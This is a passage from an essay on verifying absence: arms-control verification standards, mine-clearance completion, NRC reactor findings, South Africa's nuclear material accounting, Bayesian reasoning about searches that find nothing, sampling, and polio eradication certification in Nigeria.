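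Wavell, writing in *Zygon*, limited Rudner's conclusion to applied science. He accepted that ethical considerations determine whether people should accept some hypotheses for social or medical purposes, but not that they play any part when the aim is purely to advance knowledge. Rudner's conclusion would still apply to inspectors, because their work is applied. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument, but concludes that scientists who advise governments must still make value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. An inspector who has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" must decide which way to round, and either choice could lead a government into a serious mistake.

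Jeffrey's approach also needs inspectors to have a probability that others will trust. In arms control, this depends partly on how willing they think the other side is to cheat. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, described how much American assumptions had changed. In the 1970s and 1980s, many analysts expected the Soviet Union to cheat and worked out elaborate ways it might do so. By 2002 warheads were no easier to count, but the Bush administration had changed its mind about Russia and signed a treaty with it that limited deployed warheads and had no verification provisions. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that neither side had any interest in evading the treaty.

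Jeffrey's advice still has some use. Inspectors can't keep every value judgement out of their work, but they can report their cut-offs and their assumptions about the state, and show how different choices would change the result.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Few authorities work with an explicit probability of completeness. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded in a 1985 book that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that negotiators have to decide for each agreement. Negotiators have usually chosen standards that are easier to apply than such a probability.

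Woolf explains that during the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this standard too weak. It believed the Soviet Union might break treaties in ways that brought no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to ignore such violations. Its new standard, "effective verification", covered smaller violations that might need a political response as well as those that threatened American security.

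The two standards were quite similar in practice. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator and adviser under Reagan, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of land-based missiles. Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without giving the Americans a very real prospect of getting "some indication thereof". This is mostly the old test of timely detection. It is also a weaker assurance than it first appears, because a real prospect of some indication is well short of a high chance of proof.

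The standard of effective verification measures something like detection probability, but only for violations large enough to matter, and it adds a deadline. It does not measure the probability that nothing remains. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. However, they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and without these things the missiles would have little military value. The CIA therefore judged that the treaty met the standard even though a few missiles might remain hidden.

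This treats F as small for a few leftover missiles and large only for a working force. That was sensible for missiles that needed crews, bases and test flights, but it would be much less so for a seed stock of smallpox, which someone could keep in a freezer and later use to grow more.

Timely detection also reduces F only if somebody responds. An article in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009) lists three questions for judging whether a treaty is effectively verifiable, one of which is whether remedies could reverse the damage in time. The other two are whether the country's means of detection outmatch the other side's ability to hide, and whether the treaty meets the country's needs given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation. Woolf notes that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s doubted that the United States would respond to Soviet cheating even if it found some.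 If they were right, better satellites would have given the United States more warning without making it much safer.

Verification that is effective at first can also weaken after the weapons are gone. The INF Treaty's on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles, and *The Foreign Service Journal* (2020) argued that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a new banned missile, and withdrew in 2019.

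### Reasonable effort in mine clearance

The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention gives states that join it ten years to destroy all the anti-personnel mines in mined areas under their control, though they can ask for more time. A mined area is one that is dangerous because mines are present or suspected. States must make "every effort" to identify these areas, but the Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Reflections and understandings on the implementation and completion of Article 5* (2018) explains that they don't have to search every square metre of the country.

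Surveyors are supposed to interview enough credible local people, record their names and contact details, and use a written method to decide from the evidence which land is suspect. If this investigation is good enough, a state can release land without having anyone search it with a metal detector. The international standards for mine action accept some residual risk, which they define as the risk left after "all reasonable effort" to find and remove explosives and every suspicion of them.

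This is a standard of effort. It resembles the rule for waiting, because effort stops being reasonable when more searching would cost a great deal and probably find very little. A farmer cannot learn from it how likely a particular field is to be safe. A state can fully meet the standard even if a minefield that no surviving witness remembers lies under a forest. A careless survey could also make completion easier by finding fewer areas to clear, so much depends on the quality of the survey.

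Since 2006, states have used agreed wording to declare mine clearance complete. The state declares that it has destroyed all anti-personnel mines in the areas where it knew or suspected there were any. It also promises to report any mined areas it discovers later, keep civilians out and destroy the mines as an urgent priority. It does not claim that areas nobody suspected are free of mines. Nobody has to approve the declaration. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation described it as one-way communication and recommended that states discuss a draft with the Committee first.

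The treaty did not say what should happen if a state found a minefield after its deadline. The rule states adopted in 2012 closely follows the Standing Committee on Mine Clearance's *Proposed rational response to States Parties discovering previously unknown mined areas* (2012). The state must immediately tell the other parties and destroy the mines as soon as possible. If it can't finish before the parties' next meeting, it should ask for a new deadline, as early as possible and no more than ten years away. The rule covers newly laid mines as well as old ones. A state can't dismiss an area as residual contamination once it knows or suspects that the area contains mines, however hard it is to reach.

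States have needed this rule. Many that had declared completion have since discovered unknown mined areas or face new ones, according to *Article 5*, a summary on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. Such a discovery need not discredit the survey if no reasonable survey would have found the mines, but people may already have been walking over them for years.

An effort standard is easier to defend for old minefields than for hidden weapons. Most governments want to find their old mines, and waiting for certainty would keep farmers off land that is probably safe. A government that is hiding shells can make a show of effort while steering inspectors away from them.

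### "Reasonable assurance" at Vogtle

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a company run a reactor in the United States, it has to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger public health and safety. In a 2009 decision about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission said that reasonable assurance was based on sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations, and did not mean 95 per cent confidence or any other percentage.

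For newer reactors, the NRC turns much of this judgement into a list. A combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, sets out the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and an acceptance criterion for each. One criterion might require a valve to close within a certain time. When it issues the licence, the NRC must be satisfied that meeting all the criteria would give reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to the licence and the law. Before the company can load fuel and start operating, the NRC must find that the plant has met the criteria.

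The first such finding concerned unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. On 3 August 2022 the NRC found that the reactor met every acceptance criterion on a list of nearly 400. The agency had largely decided how safe a reactor should be when it issued the licence in 2012, so it did not have to decide that again.

An agreed list appeals to a company spending billions of dollars because the regulator can't keep adding demands and anyone can see which items are still open. Iraq might have welcomed one too. But the finding is only as reliable as the list and the tests. In 2021 NRC inspectors faulted the builders of unit 3 for electrical cables that lacked the required separation, and for failing to catch and correct the problem themselves. The company had to fix this before the finding, but if everyone had overlooked the fault, the item could have been passed as complete.

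Other faults may fall outside the list. In early 2023, months after the NRC made its finding, start-up tests revealed a vibrating pipe in unit 3's cooling system, and the company delayed the start to fix it. Such tests are partly meant to catch what earlier checks missed. The fault didn't make the finding false, because the NRC had found only that the plant met the listed criteria.

Disarmament has no equivalent of a start-up test, which can reveal a fault that a checklist missed. If a list of disarmament tasks leaves out a weapon that inspectors don't know about, a state can complete every task and keep the weapon, and inspectors may never see any sign of it.

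## Checking the declared past against the records

A state can leave a nuclear weapon off its list, but making one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which usually requires big plants and years to produce. Inspectors can try to estimate from a plant's history how much it made. If the state has declared less than that, it needs to explain the difference.

The state submits an initial declaration of the nuclear material it holds. Inspectors then collect the operating records of the plants that made or used the material, and weigh and sample the material that is there now so that they don't depend entirely on the state's figures. They draw up a material balance from the records and measurements, and ask the state to explain any difference between the two. The same method works in principle for nerve agent or anthrax, and inspectors tried it in Iraq with much poorer records.

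### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call this difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. A glossary from the US Department of Energy gives an equation for it, which in plain words is:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with highly enriched uranium containing 200 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that bombs need. It receives another 1,000 kg of uranium-235 and ships out 980 kg, so it should have 220 kg left. Inspectors measure 195 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore 25 kg. This equals the IAEA's "significant quantity" for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

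The significance of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the plant. If the plant only stores items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. But a plant that processes uranium as a gas, liquid or powder will nearly always show some MUF, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks inside the pipes.

Inspectors therefore need to decide how large the MUF must be before they raise an alarm. Suppose their measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is missing. They should set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.5 kg. If someone has taken 25 kg, the measured MUF will exceed 16.5 kg about 80 per cent of the time.

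Now suppose the standard deviation is 100 kg. To keep the same rate of false alarms, the inspectors have to set the alarm at about 165 kg. A plant that has lost 25 kg, enough for a bomb, will then pass the test about 92 per cent of the time, and a plant that has lost nothing will pass 95 per cent of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that nothing is missing. If the inspectors lowered the alarm level enough to catch the 25 kg loss 80 per cent of the time, they would also accuse about 72 per cent of the plants that had lost nothing.

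Measurement errors tend to grow with the amount of material a plant handles. An error of 1 per cent is 10 kg for a plant that has processed 1,000 kg, and 100 kg for one that has processed 10,000 kg. In a working plant, inspectors can install better instruments and draw up the balance more often, but nobody can now weigh what a plant discharged in 1982. Inspectors therefore can't establish from accounting alone whether a state has fully declared a large past programme, even if the state is honest and helpful.

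### South Africa opens its books

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA that September and submitted its initial declaration on 30 October. The declaration covered hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium but did not mention a weapons programme, although many governments suspected there had been one. The IAEA's member states, meeting at its General Conference, had already asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material and installations was complete.

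The Pilot Enrichment Plant, near Pretoria, produced all the highly enriched uranium made in South Africa. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits it into a product that contains more uranium-235 and a much larger leftover stream, called tails, that contains less. The pilot plant produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years after an accidental gas reaction shut it down in August 1979.

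South Africa at first offered the inspectors the plant's operating records, but the team did not think these were enough, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa then also supplied the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power stations, and figures for imported uranium. But it withheld the shipping documents for some of the imports to protect its suppliers, so the team could not check those amounts against the suppliers' paperwork.

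Inspection agreements required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked a random selection for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen. The records covered which parts of the plant were running, how much electricity it used, and what went in and came out. The inspectors could use this information to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. In PNNL's oral history, an inspector recalls doing the sums with hand calculators.

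The inspectors also had to consider whether the records were forgeries. South Africa let them take some samples away, and the FBI and agencies from other countries tested the age of the ink and paper and all found that the dates were right. The inspector with the calculator had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of individual operators and didn't think anyone could fake them. An outsider can't easily check that impression, but forgery would also have been difficult for a practical reason. To hide a batch of uranium, someone would have had to alter the registers of what went into the plant and what came out, and probably the electricity figures too, so that they all still agreed.

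The records agreed with one another and with the declared production, but the team found an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance at each of the two enrichment plants. It suggested that poor measurement might explain both, and reported in September 1992 that it had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete.

### Working backwards from the leftovers

Most of the uncertainty at the pilot plant came from the tails. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the plant, had measured its highly enriched uranium carefully but thought the tails were worth very little. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the corporation, explained that the tails held far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did (Stumpf 1995). They were stored in more than 270 cylinders, and nobody had mixed the contents evenly or analysed them accurately enough for the inspectors.

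The tails can also be used to estimate how much the plant produced, as Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, did from outside. Let F, P and T be the weights of the natural uranium fed in, the enriched product and the tails, and let f, p and t be the share of uranium-235 in each. Uranium that goes into the plant has to come out again, and so does the uranium-235:

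F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

Combining the two equations to remove F gives the amount of uranium-235 in the product:

pP = T × (f − t) × p / (p − f)

Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the corporation put the average for the tails at 0.456 per cent. Enrichment had therefore removed about 2.55 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram of tails. Cochran attributed about 295,000 kg of tails to making highly enriched uranium for weapons, which gives 752 kg of uranium-235. The last term in the formula raises this to 758 kg if the product was 90 per cent uranium-235.

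The corporation's figure for the tails had a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, or 0.71 grams per kilogram. Across about 370,000 kg of tails, that gives a standard deviation of about 263 kg for the total. Cochran's estimate was 758 kg, plus or minus 526 kg at two standard deviations.

Using this balance alone, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a 25 kg loss. An 80 per cent chance would have required a loss of about 650 kg, almost the entire stock of about 662 kg that Cochran thought South Africa had declared.

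The corporation had said publicly that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the stock was probably between 88 and 105 kg short, though he acknowledged that the gap might be smaller. A shortfall of that size was less than half a standard deviation, so it gave no statistical reason to suspect South Africa. But it was enough uranium-235 for about two bombs of the type South Africa had built. Cochran recommended measuring the tails properly, but warned that this could widen the gap as easily as close it.

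This way of estimating past production from physical traces is called nuclear archaeology. Inspectors can also use it on some reactors that made plutonium. Neutrons gradually change the trace elements in a graphite core, so a sample of the graphite can indicate how many neutrons the reactor produced and therefore roughly how much plutonium it could have made. A government would find it much harder to fake the core's composition than to destroy a logbook.

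However, the traces have to survive. By the time the inspectors visited the pilot plant, South Africa had dismantled and removed the part that produced the most highly enriched uranium. The inspectors also tried to estimate how much uranium was in the waste, which was stored in thousands of drums on a hill where cobras and pythons lived. They couldn't take a properly random sample because they would have needed access to every drum, including the last one in the last row.

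Cochran's margin of error was wide, about 70 per cent of his estimate, because nobody had measured the tails well. Even much better measurements can leave a large uncertainty. If a country had made 10,000 kg of plutonium and inspectors could estimate this to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty would be 500 kg, more than 60 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

### The weapons programme

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The country had also started on a seventh. The government had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before it signed the inspection agreement. It finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents the day before de Klerk's speech.

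Stumpf argued that South Africa had been under no obligation to reveal any of this earlier. The NPT applies only from the day a state joins, and the General Conference had asked only about nuclear material and facilities. On this narrow reading, the 1991 declaration could have been complete, because a list of material can include every kilogram of bomb uranium without recording what it was for.

The amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had strongly suggested a weapons programme. Apart from weapons, the main use for uranium this enriched was as fuel for a small research reactor, which needed much less of it. In PNNL's oral history, one inspector recalled being relieved that South Africa had admitted to the programme, because otherwise the inspectors would have had to say so themselves.

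The inspectors had learned less from their visits than from their calculations. In 1992, acting on information they had received, they asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, were told that it was a store and workshop, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had drilled two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests but never used them. Stumpf later wrote that it had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts. The inspectors had also been told that a disused building near Pretoria had housed a general research facility. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) says that in October 1992, a month after their report, they found equipment there for nuclear experiments and metalworking.

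After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors returned with nuclear weapons experts. They compared the weapon makers' records with the Atomic Energy Corporation's and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. They also matched the identification numbers on surviving parts to the logbooks for each weapon. But South Africa had kept no record of dismantling its first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. It also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments, because its staff had treated this as ordinary metal.

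### "Reasonable to conclude"

The IAEA reported its findings in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993). The team had re-examined particular periods when the pilot plant was running or shut down, and had studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. This work substantially reduced the discrepancy, although the report does not give its size before or after.

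The agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 leaving the plant was "consistent with the uranium feed", and that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report".

"Consistent" means only that the evidence does not contradict the declaration, and the less precise the evidence is, the less likely it is to contradict it. A balance with an error of hundreds of kilograms would be consistent with South Africa's declaration, but also with one that left out a couple of bombs. The finding on capacity is probably the stronger of the two because it did not rely on the badly measured tails. It did rely on South Africa's operating records, so it mattered a great deal that they were detailed and apparently genuine. The report gave no margin of error for either finding.

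South Africa's openness also influenced the inspectors. The country let them visit every site they asked to see, including some it had not listed, and gave them a standing invitation to return. One inspector says in PNNL's oral history that the more open a state is, the more its inspectors can accept. This is reasonable, because a state hiding uranium takes a risk each time it lets inspectors choose where to go. But a dishonest state that was confident of its hiding place could be just as open, and openness cannot reduce the measurement error on the tails.

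The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives a different explanation, that the figures for highly enriched uranium came to agree because previously unreported uranium from South Africa's weapons programme was added in. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's report, which compared the plant's capacity with the original 1991 declaration and found that the weapons uranium had been under inspection from the start.

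The verdict did not cover the discrepancy at the larger plant, which was still unexplained in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority, presumably because low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. According to the Belfer Center, South Africa did not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material, until the agency's statement for 2010.

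Barletta and Ellington note that most experts nevertheless regarded South Africa's disarmament as complete after the 1993 report. Stumpf thought that the 21-month investigation had put South Africa under a lot of unnecessary pressure, and that in other circumstances this might have derailed disarmament.

### Reopening the case

Repeating the investigation now would be hard. The inspectors had recommended that South Africa keep its remaining weapons records for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy them. They later followed trucks full of papers into the desert and watched over the burning. Destroying the records was sensible in one respect, since they could have helped someone else build a bomb.

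The IAEA kept its notes locked up and did not share the details with its member states. Kelley (2020) reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that by 2004 the agency could find almost none of its detailed records. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley was the only member of the team with clearance to examine the weapon designs, and he had to reconstruct much of the story from memory. The first lesson in his later study of disarmament is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly.

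Kelley accepts the main result, writing that the team was able to confirm that South Africa's declarations were correct. His doubts concern centrifuges, a different and more efficient way of enriching uranium. South Africa told the inspectors in 1992 that it had abandoned its centrifuge programme the year before. Kelley writes that some of its facilities continued to support centrifuge work after the weapons programme ended. In 1993 a former weapons workshop was still making magnets of the size and strength used in centrifuges. He thinks this may have helped the smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which supplied enrichment technology to Iran and Libya.

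None of this is evidence that South Africa kept any highly enriched uranium. However, even a perfect material balance would not have exposed the work on magnets, because making magnets uses no uranium.

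## What a search that finds nothing shows

Inspectors can use accounting to check a state's figures for the plants they know about, but they have to search for anything else. Most searches find nothing, either because nothing is there or because the inspectors missed something. How much this should reassure them depends mainly on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would find something if it were there.

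Suppose that before a search the inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is hiding weapons. Call this probability h, and the detection probability d. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either the state has no weapons, which has probability 1 − h, or it has some and the inspectors miss them, which has probability h × (1 − d). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that weapons remain:

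h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is hiding weapons, and a search has probability d of finding them if they exist. If the search finds nothing and d is 0.8, the probability that the state is hiding weapons falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5 per cent. If d is only 0.3, it falls to 0.14/0.94, or about 15 per cent. Out of 100 such states, 84 would pass the better search with 4 of them still hiding weapons, and 94 would pass the weaker one with 14 still hiding them. A search that could not have found anything leaves the probability at 20 per cent, however many inspectors take part.

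The conclusion also depends on the starting suspicion. A government that was 60 per cent sure the state was cheating would still put the chance at 23 per cent after the better search. But a search that finds nothing multiplies every government's odds by the same factor, 1 − d. With d at 0.8, odds of 1 to 4 that the state is hiding weapons become 1 to 20, and odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 10. Inspectors can therefore report a detection probability and let each government apply it to its own suspicions, which is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. They still have to make assumptions, because d depends on where they think a state would hide things.

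Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Five such searches with d at 0.3 would bring the 20 per cent down to about 4 per cent. But if d is 0.3 because the state lets inspectors into only 30 per cent of its buildings, and these are the same buildings every time, the later visits reveal almost nothing about old weapons.

### Arguments from ignorance

Concluding that something is false because nobody has proved it true is called an argument from ignorance. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out that it has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, and that logic textbooks still use it as an example of bad reasoning, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence.

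The philosopher Douglas Walton tried to separate reasonable arguments from a lack of evidence from fallacious ones. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) discusses one of his examples, which starts from the premise that nobody has proved quintozene, a fungicide, harmful to humans. This is reassuring only if toxicologists have run studies that would probably have revealed any harm.

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that arguments from ignorance vary in strength, that some are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. One such example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. People would have failed to disprove ghosts whether or not there were any, so the failure is hardly evidence either way. By the same reasoning, a search that finds nothing is strong evidence about a small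 bunker but very weak evidence about a desert. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford extended this approach to other supposed fallacies, such as circular arguments, whose strength they also took to depend on content rather than form.

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence whenever inspectors were more likely to find nothing if the weapons were gone than if some remained. This is nearly always true to some extent, though the evidence may be very weak, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too sweeping. Finding nothing can also count against a state, as when inspectors dig where it says it blew up its shells and find no fragments.

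Tuzet (2015), writing about trials, warned against confusing a lack of evidence with a negative test result. He also distinguished what is plausibly true from what a court should take as true. Iraq blurred this second distinction when it argued that the inspectors had to clear it. A court that acquits for lack of evidence is applying a presumption and may still think the defendant probably did it.

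### Sampling and the rule of three

Inspectors can sometimes calculate a detection probability exactly. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, each supposed to contain 5 kg of uranium-235, and the state has secretly filled five of them with sand. The missing 25 kg is the IAEA's significant quantity. The inspectors open 45 containers, chosen at random, and leave 55 shut. They miss the theft only if all five falsified containers are among the 55. One of the five has a 55 in 100 chance of being there, the next then has a 54 in 99 chance, and so on:

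(55/100) × (54/99) × (53/98) × (52/97) × (51/96) ≈ 0.046

Opening 45 containers therefore gives a detection probability of just over 95 per cent, and 44 would fall just short. Smaller thefts are harder to rule out. For the same assurance, the inspectors would have to open 78 containers if the state had falsified only two, and 95 if it had falsified one.

In a store of 10,000 containers, inspectors would need to open about 4,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five fakes. If 500 containers, or 5 per cent of the store, were fake, opening about 59 would give them the same chance. Even in a store this large, a sample of 59 is reasonable if a state would have to falsify hundreds of containers to gain anything. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a violation they are trying to detect before they choose a sample.

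A related calculation applies to equipment that might fail, such as a safety valve. If the valve fails at a rate r and each trial is independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent.

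A valve with a failure rate of 1 per cent would get through 300 trials without failing only about 5 per cent of the time. But passing 300 trials doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the valve's true failure rate is below 1 per cent, since that also depends on what people believed about the valve beforehand. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure, whether of a valve or of an AI system. Inspectors can settle the question for 100 containers by opening all of them, but no number of successful trials can show that a valve will never fail.

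### When the assumptions fail

The container calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random. If the state knows that they always open the containers nearest the door, it can put the five fakes at the back, and inspectors who open 45 containers will find none of them.

Random choice can still mislead if the inspectors choose in batches. Suppose 100 containers, five of them fake, stand on ten pallets of ten, and the inspectors pick five pallets at random and open everything on them. If all five fakes are on one pallet, the inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding them, whereas picking 50 containers individually would give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. The same mistake can undermine the rule of three, because 300 trials of a valve on one warm afternoon are closer to a single trial of how it behaves in warm weather. Similarly, none of the shuttle's earlier flights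 had tested its O-rings in a frost.

The test itself has to work. If the inspectors' instrument detects only 70 per cent of the fakes it measures, opening 45 containers gives a detection probability of about 85 per cent instead of 95. Inspectors could make up for this by opening more containers if the instrument misses fakes at random. If it can't tell this particular fake from uranium, opening all 100 won't help.

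The state might also move containers between inspections. Inspectors who check one shed on Monday and another on Tuesday can open every container in both and find nothing wrong, because overnight the state swapped the fakes in the second shed for genuine containers from the first. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sheds at once or by sealing each container after they check it. Without a measure like this, the detection probability could be close to zero even though the inspectors opened every container.

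### Waiting for a disease to disappear

Health authorities have developed methods for certifying an absence more fully than anyone else. Their task is easier than disarmament in two respects: a virus doesn't deliberately avoid inspectors, and it has to keep infecting people to survive. Artillery shells can lie in a barn for decades, and another year without a search provides no evidence about whether they are there. A virus that is still spreading gives health workers new chances to notice it every month, so a long period with no reported cases is evidence that it is gone, as a search that found nothing would be.

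The World Health Organization (WHO) accepted that a country was free of smallpox only after health workers had actively searched for at least two years without finding a case. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an obvious rash, and patients usually infected others within two or three weeks, so a chain of infection lasting two years would have produced more than 30 visible cases. Even if searchers had only a 30 per cent chance of noticing each case, and their misses were independent, the chance of missing 30 in a row would have been about 1 in 44,000. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

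Polio is much harder to detect. Only about one in 200 infections with type 1, the last wild type still spreading, causes paralysis, and the other 199 infected people can pass on the virus unnoticed. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 infections for a 95 per cent chance of at least one case of paralysis. As vaccination slows the spread, 600 infections can take a long time to accumulate.

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations that included chance to estimate how long a population must go without a paralytic case before polio can be considered locally extinct. In a population of 200,000, the probability that silent infections were continuing could still be as high as 38 per cent after two years without a paralytic case. It took more than three years to be 95 per cent certain that the virus had died out locally. After five years, the probability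 of silent transmission could still be between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

The polio programme had already adopted a three-year wait. The Global Commission for Certification, whose members chair the six regional polio commissions, will decide whether the world is free of the disease. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022), the three years came from experience with smallpox, with an allowance for infections that cause no paralysis. The report acknowledges that the figure had "little scientific basis", though later modelling suggested that it was probably right. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* gives modelling a larger role, saying it was part of the deliberations that led to certification of the Americas in 1994. That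 modelling assumed perfect surveillance, with clinics noticing and reporting every paralysed patient.

Clinics miss some polio cases, so the eradication programme needs a way to measure how many. Health workers are supposed to report every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly become weak and floppy, a condition called acute flaccid paralysis, and to send stool samples to a laboratory. Most of these children have something other than polio. If a district reports the expected number of them, its clinics would probably have noticed polio as well, whereas health workers in a district that reports none may not be looking. Laboratories also test sewage for poliovirus and check whether the samples contain other gut viruses. If a sampling site rarely yields any of these, a negative result there is only weak evidence that polio is absent.

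### Nigeria's two silent years

On 24 July 2014 Nigeria recorded what appeared to be its last case of wild polio. After 12 months without another, WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *WHO Removes Nigeria from Polio Endemic List* announced that Nigeria had interrupted transmission for the first time. Certification still required three years without cases, according to Daily Monitor's *WHO removes Nigeria from list of polio endemic countries*.

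In July 2016, wild poliovirus was found in two paralysed patients in Borno, a state in north-east Nigeria. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of four paralysed patients and four infected but healthy contacts. Genetic tests weakly linked the virus to one last seen in the region in 2013. It had probably been spreading there undetected rather than arriving from abroad.

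Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier model that used data up to March 2015 and put the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus at 84 per cent. It also gave a better than 99 per cent chance that, if the virus was still there, a case would appear by the end of 2015. No case appeared, so by Bayes' rule the two figures implied a chance of 0.2 per cent or less that the virus remained. In fact, the virus was still there. That could have been chance, but it is far more plausible that the modellers had overestimated the detection probability. They had allowed for imperfect surveillance only crudely, by halving the assumed number of cases per infection.

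Nightingale and colleagues calculated the probability of detection from the probability of each step. An infection comes to light through a clinic only if the child becomes paralysed (about 0.5 per cent), someone reports it (about 90 per cent in a district that meets its reporting target), a health worker collects adequate samples, and the laboratory finds the virus in them (97 per cent). The product of these probabilities is less than half a per cent per infected child. Sewage sampling can detect an infection only if the child lives near a sampling site and is shedding virus when someone takes the sample. The model combines these small probabilities across all the children in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas to estimate the chance of detecting the virus in a given month if at least one area had about one infection per 100,000 children.

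If poliovirus was still present in Nigeria, the chance of detecting it in any given month was only 5 to 9 per cent between 2014 and 2016. At a constant 7 per cent, 23 months without a detection would multiply the odds that the virus remained by 0.93²³, or about 0.19. If those odds were even at the start, the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus would then be 84 per cent. The full model gave 85 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 90. Nigeria greatly expanded its sewage testing after 2016, and by August 2020, when it was certified free of wild polio, the modelled probability had risen to 98 per cent.

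These figures are more sensible than the earlier forecast, but the modellers knew both outcomes before they started. Almost any probability short of near certainty would have been consistent with the cases in 2016. The result also depends on how small an outbreak the model has to rule out. When the modellers set this threshold at one infection per 10,000 children, the model wrongly gave a high probability of freedom from infection as early as mid-2015.

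The container calculation assumes that a fake is as likely to be in an opened container as in a shut one. The equivalent assumption failed in Borno, where conflict kept out both the vaccinators who could have stopped the virus and the health workers who could have found it. The virus was therefore most likely to survive where surveillance was weakest. The usual indicators didn't reveal this. Most local government areas were reporting acute flaccid paralysis at ten times the target rate or more, but a high rate among families who can reach a clinic is little evidence about those who can't.

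Conflict can also disrupt clinics and sewage sampling together, which makes their results less independent. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two and thought allowing for it might slightly lengthen the wait.

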